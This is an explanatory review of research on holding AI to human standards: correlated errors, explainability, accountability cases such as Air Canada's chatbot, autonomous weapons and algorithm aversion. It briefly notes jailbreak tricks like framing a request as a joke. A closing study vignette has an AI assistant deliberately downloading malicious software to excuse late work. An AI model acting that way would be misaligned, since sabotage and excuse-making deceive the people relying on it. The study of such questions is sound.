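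Schneier and Sanders see some of the oddities of language models as humanlike. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers in opinion polls. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming the request is only a joke, also work on people. Schneier and Sanders recommend keeping the safeguards that still work and adding others that people would never put up with, such as asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers.

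### Predicting where a model will succeed

People decide what to use a model for by guessing what it is good at. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 such judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of test.

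For most pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. The changes they did make followed a pattern. A wrong answer about chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom didn't change their estimate of its arithmetic.

These habits make sense with people but can mislead with machines. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The simpler one can do nothing else. The better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tries out the simpler model gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user who sees the better model do multivariable calculus trusts it with all three subjects and gives it 100 questions on each. It gets the single-variable questions wrong, so this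 user ends up with 100 wrong answers and the other user with none, even though the better model can answer every question the simpler one can.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small program to predict people's estimates and compared the predictions with eight models' actual answers. When wrong answers and missed opportunities counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best. For a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if at least 99 percent sure, GPT-4 came last. But scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the result is stronger evidence that capable models can inspire false confidence than that they are much worse in practice. All eight models are also long out of date.

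Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*: people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. The researchers gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people 67 percent, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Participants asked to predict ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on those problems.

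The same assumption led people to use ChatGPT for the wrong problems. In another experiment, participants chose either a person or the AI to solve each of 60 problems, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants settled on that policy, while 34 percent chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73 percent found the best policy. Making a machine seem human apparently encourages people to expect it to make the same kinds of errors as a person.

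People may also give up on a useful system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents failed answers from a parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it doesn't help, and neither does advice on baby food. But parents who saw the stranger kind of answer lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39 percent of them wanted a link to it, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more understandable kind. Such a strange answer would be worrying from a person, but this chatbot was highly accurate overall.

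In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users' beliefs about a system's accuracy were the best predictor of whether they would hand it a task. These beliefs carried over unevenly from one kind of task to another, so a company that puts grammar checking and travel planning into the same chatbot risks having people trust it too much with one and too little with the other.

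### A thousand decisions

So far the comparison has been between one person and one machine. But a single AI system can do the work of thousands of people, and its mistakes may then be correlated, meaning they tend to occur together.

Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 decisions a month, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 50, whether the errors are correlated or not. What changes is the standard deviation, or roughly how far a typical month strays from 50. If n decisions each have a probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of errors is

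np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors. The rest comes from the pairs of decisions, and there are so many pairs that even a modest correlation makes a big difference:

| | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | 50 | about 7 |
| Correlated errors (ρ = 0.2) | 50 | about 98 |

With independent errors, nearly every month has between 36 and 64 errors. With correlated errors, the insurer might have four months with none and then one with 250, which gives about the same average and spread as the second row. A complaints department that can correct 80 errors a month will easily handle the independent errors, but with the correlated ones it will have nothing to do for four months and then leave 170 customers waiting.

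Asking several times also helps less when errors are correlated. If three independent checkers are each wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 5 percent of the time, and the second and third checkers will add expense without improving accuracy.

### Rejected by everyone

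Correlated errors can also fall on the same person. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. A qualified applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them is one in ten billion if the employers make their mistakes independently, but one in ten if they all use the same system.

Both arrangements produce 1,000 wrongful rejections for every 1,000 applicants. With independent employers, about 650 applicants get at least one, and nearly all of those also get an offer from another employer. With the shared system, 100 applicants get all ten rejections and the other 900 get none. A defender who says that human recruiters also turn away 10 percent of good people is right about each employer, but those 100 applicants would have found work if people had made the decisions.

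Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) called this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, they proved that employers can end up with worse workers overall when they all switch to the same, more accurate system. As a simplified example, suppose the staff of two firms each overlook an outstanding applicant 10 percent of the time, independently. Both firms miss her only 1 percent of the time. If both then adopt the same system, which overlooks her 8 percent of the time, each firm's decisions become more accurate, but she goes unhired eight times as often. Neither firm has a reason to switch back, because doing so alone would only make its own decisions less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved only that this can happen, and a sufficiently accurate system would make everyone better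 off.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring shared failures by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If three systems are each wrong about 10 percent of people, all three should fail the same person by chance one time in 1,000. If they do so 20 times in 1,000, something connects their errors. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people more often. In 2023 Connor Toups, Bommasani and others examined commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and images, and found some users whom every available system got wrong. Improvements to individual systems rarely helped those users.

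Some cases are hard for everyone, so a high figure on this measure doesn't prove that shared data or software is the cause. If a recording is mostly traffic noise, ten independent listeners would probably all mishear it. But knowing the cause doesn't help someone whose accent every system mishears.

Employers might hope to avoid monoculture by buying from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even across companies.

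The pattern varies. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a catch, like the one in its title (you need to bring the car). Weaker models whose weights anyone can download failed on the most similar sets of questions. The five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7. So without testing two systems on the same cases, an employer can't assume that they err independently because they have different makers, or that they err alike because both are strong.

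Models seem to resemble one another more than they resemble people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that when models estimated how hard exam questions would be for students, they agreed more with each other than with the students' actual results. If the same is true of their mistakes, a person will often be a more useful check on a model than a second model.

### One repair for every employer

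A shared system does have the advantage that one repair can help everybody. Suppose the ten employers' system rejects good applicants because they took a few years off to raise children. An auditor can run thousands of old applications through it, discover the pattern, and have the developer correct it for all ten employers at once. With human recruiters, someone would have to find the prejudice in ten separate departments and persuade each to change. A month with 250 similar errors is also easier to notice than five months with 50 unrelated ones each.

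A shared system keeps making the same mistake everywhere until someone audits it and makes a repair that works. Waymo's cars, for example, still drove past some stopped school buses after the company had sent a software fix to its whole fleet.

The example of the ten employers also makes people look better than they are, because it assumes that human recruiters make mistakes independently. Recruiters go to the same universities, read the same advice and often have the same prejudices. Suppose that 8 percent of good applicants have something on their CV that puts off every recruiter, such as a long gap. Then at least 8 percent will get ten rejections without any AI, and the shared system makes things only slightly worse. Anyone who blames or excuses the system should first find out how correlated the human decisions were. Toups and colleagues made one such comparison for the diagnosis of skin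 disease. They found that the AI systems failed patients more uniformly in some racial groups than in others, a difference that did not appear in the dermatologists' diagnoses.

Employers can also keep some of the independence they would otherwise lose. Just one of the ten could have a person reread every application the system turned down, without telling her what the system had decided. If she wrongly rejected 10 percent of the good ones, the share of good applicants with no offer from anybody would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent. It would stay closer to 10 percent if she disliked gaps in a CV as much as the system did.

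## Must a machine explain itself and answer for its mistakes better than people do?

A good applicant who gets ten rejections will probably want to know why. If the employers all use the same neural network, perhaps nobody can tell her. Its developers never wrote rules for choosing between applicants, because the network learned its own method in training. Critics call such systems opaque, meaning that it is hard to find out why they reached a decision.

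In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should use AI for decisions that seriously affect people unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of them. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. But human recruiters may not know why they reject applicants either, so a defender of AI can accuse the committee of a double standard. That accusation is a moral claim about what anyone may fairly demand of a machine, rather than a complaint about one inconsistent critic.

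### Do people know why they decide?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this accusation. They think people should have a right to an explanation when an algorithm makes a decision about them. What they oppose is demanding a deeper kind of explanation from algorithms than from people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We accept a person's decision as sufficiently explained when the person gives ordinary reasons for it.
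2. Those reasons don't reveal the process in the brain that led to the decision, and people often make them up afterwards.
3. Developers can get reasons of the same ordinary kind from AI systems.
4. Therefore it is unjustified to demand that AI systems reveal their inner workings as well.

The first step relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. You can explain why Mary stayed at home on Saturday night by describing the molecules in her body, by describing how her brain works, or by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Dennett called the third way the "intentional stance". As far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has ever required a human decision-maker to explain a decision in either of the other ways. A car insurer that uses an algorithm could likewise tell a customer that she would have got the cheapest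 rate if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night. She can understand and act on that, which she couldn't do with a list of a million weights.

They support the second step with evidence from psychology and law. A review of research on hostile pretrial publicity concluded that it affects judges about as much as jurors, however hard both try to be impartial. Judges who have decided which outcome is fair sometimes search past cases until they find one that seems to support it. People can keep only three or four relationships in mind at a time, but a sentencing judge may have to weigh many more. Robin K. Hill's case for human decision-makers relied on people sometimes recognising their own bias, but this research suggests they often don't.

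Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that committees help much, even though members have to justify their views to one another. They cite a well-known experiment in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked better than giving no reason, although it says nothing. (The empty reason made no difference, however, when the person wanted to copy 20 pages instead of five, so people may pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake.)

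Much of this evidence shows that people are biased, which isn't quite the same as showing that their stated reasons are false. "Choice blindness" experiments, which Buckner uses to support the same conclusion, are more direct. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made, so the reasons they gave can't have been what led to their actual choice. But picking a face takes a moment, while a judge may spend weeks on a written judgment and has to deal with the arguments of both sides. The evidence that people's stated reasons are often false is therefore stronger for quick impressions, such as a recruiter's first look at a CV, than for careful work.

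Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes. Parole decisions need regular independent review whether a person or a machine makes them, while ranking web pages needs much less. Some people point out that one algorithm can affect millions of lives. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court can too, and that both then need the stricter standard. They accept that regulators could justifiably hold AI to a higher standard than people if it became much more accurate and fairer than them, but they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could also be more transparent.

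### A plane and a picture of a dog

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) make that argument in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and describe two kinds of situation in which they think a higher standard is justified. The first is a malfunction. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent a wrong reading of the plane's angle to an automatic control system. In the language of the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. Engineers need to know a fact about the system's design, which is that it relied heavily on a single sensor.

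Zerilli and colleagues could answer that investigators look beyond ordinary reasons when people make mistakes too. After a pilot's mistake, they ask how long he had slept, what training he had, and whether he was ill. Günther and Kasirzadeh consider a similar case, in which a patient swears at people because of a neurological disorder, not because he wishes to insult them. They answer that we know too little about the brain to explain most human decisions in this way, whereas engineers can often find out how a machine works. People also choose a machine's design, so they are more responsible for what it does than for what another person does. If we should make decisions as transparent as we reasonably can, we should normally require more transparency from machines than from people.

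Two recent legal papers support the point about cost. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) compares an admissions algorithm with a committee. Someone who suspects discrimination can examine the algorithm's code, but examining the committee would require sworn statements, testimony and tests for bias, which would almost certainly cost more. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people a right to test the algorithms that judge them. Suppose a lender's system gives an applicant a score of 0.73 and the pass mark is 0.80. A tester can change one fact at a time, such as her income or her address, and see which change would have got her the loan. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who would remember her file from the previous attempt.

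It is fair to ask more of someone who can easily provide it. We expect an itemised receipt from a supermarket but not from a man selling apples at the roadside. Asking more of a machine need not conflict with what Zerilli and colleagues want. Testing a lender's system with different inputs produces the ordinary kind of reason they recommend ("you would have got the loan if you had earned more"), and the lender doesn't have to reveal how the system works inside.

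Günther and Kasirzadeh's second kind of situation arises when no ordinary reason is available. They imagine a network that looks at the colours of 1,200 pixels and says whether a picture contains a dog. Somewhere inside, the network might compute a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour of one pixel, and the answer might depend on the result. Nobody can translate this into a belief like "dogs have four legs". It may be true that the network would have seen a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but that won't help anyone predict its answer to the next picture, and Dennett's kind of explanation has to help with prediction. Researchers can build a second program that describes the network in simpler terms, but they can't be sure that the description is faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems we have to demand an explanation of the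 design.

This second argument is weaker. People can't explain how they recognise a dog either, and we accept that. Decisions about loans or jobs usually depend on things like income and experience, which mean something to the applicant. If a lender's network combined them so strangely that nobody could give the applicant a usable reason, it would fail the standard we already apply to loan officers. The critic could then reject it without a double standard, and describing its layers and weights wouldn't help the applicant.

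### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, raises a different objection to the second step of the argument. Suppose a recruiter tells a candidate that she rejected him because he lacked experience. Even if that wasn't her real reason, she has now committed herself to it. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to apply the rule she announced. A reason that was false when she gave it can therefore influence what she does later.

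Follow-ups to the face experiment fit this account. When participants later chose between the same two pictures again, those the experimenter had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another study, people rated political statements, and some then received false feedback about their answers. Many didn't notice and accepted the opposite view as theirs. The change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

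The programs that explain neural networks, by contrast, have no influence on the networks. One of them, LIME, changes details of the input, observes how the network's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It might report "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". Peters imagines a system that relies on ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, while the program that explains it reports that it relies on age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

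Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which is enough to refute anyone who says they never are. He admits that no study he knows of has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. His evidence that people live up to their reasons is also indirect, since it rests on the fact that we don't often hear people accuse one another of inconsistency. But a rejected job candidate never sees the other candidates' files, so she couldn't accuse the recruiter of inconsistency even if the accusation were true. And if the recruiter made up the reason for rejecting her, applying it consistently to later candidates wouldn't help her.

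Zerilli and colleagues could also reply that developers can build a system that always follows its stated rule. A simple points score for loan applications does this more reliably than any loan officer. Peters would agree, since his argument is about complex networks. He says that if an explanation program could force a network to follow the simple rule the program reported, the network would lose the complexity that often makes it accurate. The buyer would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

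### Familiar and unfamiliar failings

Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants Zerilli and colleagues that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but denies that this would make it equally acceptable. Human minds developed slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are much alike, and we have long experience of what they lead to. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data for very different purposes. Some writers fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. We can be sure that a human official doesn't want to do that, even if we know little else about the official's motives.

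Scott Hill's other example is hiring. A prejudiced recruiter will probably be prejudiced in ways that people have seen before and can look out for. A network might discriminate in a new way, using a combination of facts that nobody has thought of as a sign of race or sex. If it also offers a plausible explanation for each decision, the discrimination will be harder to notice. Hill insists that this is no double standard, because we shouldn't let a new kind of human being make such decisions either if their hidden motives were as varied and unfamiliar.

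Some evidence about errors supports him. For example, models failed to find the words "data" and "papa" in puzzles that people found easy. But he exaggerates how much AI systems differ from one another. Elliot Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. He may also exaggerate how unstable they are. A company can keep one version of a system for years and test it on thousands of cases, while a recruiter's judgement varies with her mood.

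Zerilli and colleagues could best answer that unfamiliar failings are a reason to test a system, but not necessarily to demand explanations of it. An auditor who suspects that a network penalises women can submit the same applications under men's and women's names. This works well for suspicions the auditor already has, but badly for failings nobody has imagined. Understanding what the network computes could help the auditor work out where to look for those. So Scott Hill gives a reason for asking more of AI systems, but it weakens as people gain experience with a particular system.

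### What is the explanation for?

The disagreement is easier to resolve once we ask what the applicant would do with an explanation. Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that she needs one to plan her life. If she learns that her references were poor, she can find better ones before she applies again. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether to change her references, take another course or give up. This is true even if the decision was correct and fair, and no matter who made it, so Vaassen can demand an explanation from both the network and the human recruiter without a double standard.

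Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people mostly need to understand why a decision is correct, rather than how the algorithm reached it. A bank could show an applicant that the repayments would exceed her income, whatever its network had computed. She could then check the figures and dispute them. But this wouldn't rule out discrimination. If the bank refused her for a good reason but lent to men with the same figures, she could confirm every number in her own file and still not find out unless someone compared her case with others.

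Companies also keep some things secret that they could easily disclose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that they usually justify this by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will "game the system". *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, adds that the people who choose secrecy often benefit from it, for instance when a vendor won't say how it tested its product or whom its errors affect. The comparison with human brains doesn't justify this kind of opacity, because the vendor could publish its test results, whereas a judge can't show anyone what her neurons were doing.

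### Who answers for a mistake?

An explanation is only part of what people want after a bad decision. Suppose a bank's loan officer and its software each wrongly refuse five in every hundred good applicants. An applicant the officer refused can ask him why, argue with him and complain to his manager, who can reprimand or dismiss him. An applicant the software refused may meet a clerk who says the computer decided. This second applicant has a complaint the first doesn't, even though both faced the same risk of error.

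Zerilli and colleagues answer that we threaten people with dismissal and disgrace because their motives can lead them astray. A machine has no such motives, so in their view penalties only bring people up to the machine's level. This is a good answer for the machine, but the bank's managers, who chose the software and decided how much to spend on testing it, do have motives, such as saving money. If nobody has to answer for the software's mistakes, the managers have less reason to prevent them.

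*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. A person or organisation is accountable when they have to explain and justify their conduct to somebody who can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. The paper then reviews four obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. So many people contribute to a program that it is hard to find the one at fault. Developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable. People blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them.

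Machine learning has made the second excuse more plausible, because even the best system gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine one that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. It will misjudge about 600 of every 10,000 patients, and as long as it keeps to that rate, its developers can call each mistake expected. This resembles the excuse reading, with "all systems make errors" in place of "people make errors too". Nobody can tell from the 94 percent figure whether better training data would have prevented half of those mistakes, or whether the hospital should have had a doctor check the results. Hospitals also expect some operations to go wrong, but they still investigate whether the surgeon was careless.

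In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) give another reason why equal accuracy may not be enough. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which cover both what the decision-makers believe about them and how they act on it. Using an opaque system to decide on a loan or a parole request can violate those duties. Similarly, if an examiner marked essays by their length, without reading them, and was as accurate as a careful colleague, the students could still rightly complain, because he owed it to them to read what they wrote.

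The example also shows that people can violate the duty without AI. A parole officer who spends thirty seconds on a file gives the prisoner no more consideration than the examiner gave his students. So the duty supports holding people and machines to the same standard, and an overworked office may fall short of it with or without an algorithm. Grant and colleagues call such violations a weighty consideration against opaque systems, so other considerations could still outweigh it. If an opaque system mistakenly kept half as many people in prison as an attentive officer did, many prisoners would presumably prefer the system.

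### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked up flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Airline employees later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and it decided in his favour in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

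Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In a passage that the law scholar Kelvin Low (2024) highlights in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. The argument would have been no better if the customer, Moffatt, had spoken to an employee, because companies generally have to answer for what their employees tell customers at work. The tribunal therefore didn't need a stricter rule for machines to reject it.

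According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot told him something untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, that he relied on the information, and that he lost money as a result. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that he received $650.88 in damages because the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Nobody had to show that the chatbot made more mistakes than the airline's telephone staff. Evidence that the staff were just as unreliable would hardly have helped the airline, since it would have suggested that the airline was careless about their accuracy too.

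The case is a clear example of a company failing to shift the blame, but it settles little law. Another law scholar, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. It was also easy to say who was careless, because the airline ran the website and could have checked the chatbot's statements against its own policy. That is harder when a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a company that built it on another's model.

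### The reasonable person

Courts judge carelessness by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, not how often people err. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes applying this test to AI systems, at least where they do things people would otherwise do. She stresses that the reasonable person isn't the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. The test is therefore close to Britain's requirement that driverless cars match careful and competent drivers.

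Two old cases illustrate what the test might mean for AI. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land although his neighbour kept warning him that it could catch fire. It did, and the neighbour's property burned down. The man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court made him pay. Rane concludes that a company can't excuse its model's erratic behaviour by saying that such models are known to be erratic. If anything, that knowledge counts against the company, because it had been warned.

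In the second case, from 1949, a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because anyone could have foreseen an explosion, even though nobody could have foreseen the rat. Similarly, a company may not have foreseen the particular refund policy its chatbot invented, but it should have foreseen that the chatbot would invent something.

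In both cases the court judged what people did with something dangerous, and the test likewise works best for AI when applied to the people who build or use it. It can give odd results when applied to the system's own mistakes. A diagnostic system might miss a broken leg that any reasonable doctor would notice, and still miss far fewer serious illnesses than doctors do. Missing the leg would fail the test, although a hospital could reasonably use the system with a doctor checking for such errors. The test can also demand too little. A reasonable person sometimes slips up in a long calculation, but nobody should accept that from a calculator. Rane partly allows for this, since she wants people to hold AI to at least the human standard and, in police work, ideally to a much stricter one.

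### Robots in war

The hardest case is a weapon that chooses its own targets. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't feel fear or want revenge, and because it doesn't have to protect its own life, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, not ideal ones. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

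This is the choice reading, and it depends on whether anyone can build such a robot. In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow had already raised an objection that would remain even if someone did. He holds that an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the people it kills. Suppose an autonomous weapon massacres soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and they couldn't predict this choice. The commander didn't order the massacre and couldn't control the machine's decision. We can't punish the machine either, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

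Applying the lesson of the haystack closes part of this gap. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes misidentifies people, and sends it into a crowded town anyway, is to blame. A government can also compensate the victims' families without finding anybody guilty. But Sparrow's objection still holds if the army tested the weapon thoroughly and the commander took every reasonable precaution, because it would then be unfair to convict him of murder.

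Suppose that in some war human soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians, and robots would kill 40. Arkin's argument favours the robots, because 60 more people would survive. Sparrow could accept both numbers and still object, because a court could fairly convict the soldiers but could not fairly convict anyone for what the robots did. Someone who sides with Sparrow has to explain why the possibility of a trial matters more than those 60 lives. That would be particularly hard if the army seldom put its soldiers on trial.

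## Do people judge machines more harshly than people, and are they wrong to?

Turing predicted in 1947 that people would forgive a mathematician's blunders but show a machine "no mercy". People who accuse AI's critics of a double standard make a similar claim. Psychologists have since tested it, and found that people judge machines more harshly than humans in some studies and less harshly in others. The result depends largely on what people already know about the machine and whether they are judging its competence or its morals.

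### Forecasters that make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. They used facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to predict each one's later percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for every prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

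People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, although it was better than they were. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make them significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. The researchers call this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion". It also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person, and when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, participants who saw both the model and a person make predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 percent of them saw it do better.

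Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get 17 themselves, and people got about two. Experience roughly halved both expectations, so on this measure people learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's. They went wrong in their bets. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 percent of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with only 55 percent of those who had.

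Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would be a good reason to forgive a person. But these participants hardly learned. In one study, the average participant's estimates were off by 29.1 percentile points over the first 15 applicants and 28.6 over the next ten, while the model's were off by about 22.6. If the applicants were spread evenly across the percentiles, someone who answered "50th percentile" every time would have been off by about 25.

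### People who prefer an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found instead that people gave more weight to advice when told it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off), and could then revise their guess. Some read that the advice was the average of other participants' guesses, and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. People who read that it came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice, compared with 30 percent for the others. The results were similar when people predicted the rank of pop songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and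 the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

In another experiment, they borrowed the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Among participants who hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, 88 percent bet on it over another person, and 66 percent bet on it over themselves. The two sets of results are compatible, because the earlier participants who hadn't watched the model had also preferred it or been indifferent. People often start out with more faith in an algorithm than in a stranger, then lose it when they see the algorithm err. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human forecaster's got larger.

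Even people who prefer an algorithm may not use it enough. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged the guesses of 314 people. They would have done best to adopt its answer, but they moved their own guesses only about a third of the way towards it. A group of American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When an algorithm's advice was available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people.

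When the decision is about themselves, people don't reliably prefer a human either. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of scenarios, especially when it had some practical advantage. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between the two. Some switched to the algorithm after learning more about it, but many did not. People can also trust a machine too much. Some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, for example, gave the chatbot every problem.

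### How much safety do people demand?

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed more than 4,500 Americans about self-driving cars. In the first of three studies, only 11 percent said they would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

That reluctance can be sensible, because a careful driver may already be more than 10 percent safer than average. But people also overrate their own driving. In the second study, half the respondents thought they were safer than at least 76 percent of American drivers.

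To test for a double standard, the researchers asked a random half of the participants about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. In the third study, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. Some participants had first read that most people overrate themselves. They rated their own driving 12 points lower than the others did and wanted less safety from human drivers, but they wanted about the same safety from self-driving cars as everyone else. Overrating their own driving therefore doesn't seem to explain why people want self-driving cars to be safer. They may be less willing to believe a safety figure for a new technology.

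These were answers to hypothetical questions, and Shariff and colleagues warn that real customers may behave differently. Waymo has since attracted enough customers to keep its taxis driving millions of miles a week. If regulators share the public's caution, more people could die in crashes. A RAND report that Shariff and colleagues cite estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than people, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

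### Blaming one AI and blaming them all

People are sometimes easier on machines when judging morals rather than competence. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research by Bigman and colleagues showing that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. That may be reasonable, since a program has no ill will, as long as people still blame the managers who bought it. But in a study by Hong, people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same kind of accident.

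Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked in *The AI Double Standard* whether one AI's bad conduct damages the reputation of other AIs. Participants read about a chatbot or human office assistant that either installed ordinary software or deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to behave immorally. In the first study, with about 720 people, the bad act damaged the reputations of chatbot and human assistants to a similar degree.

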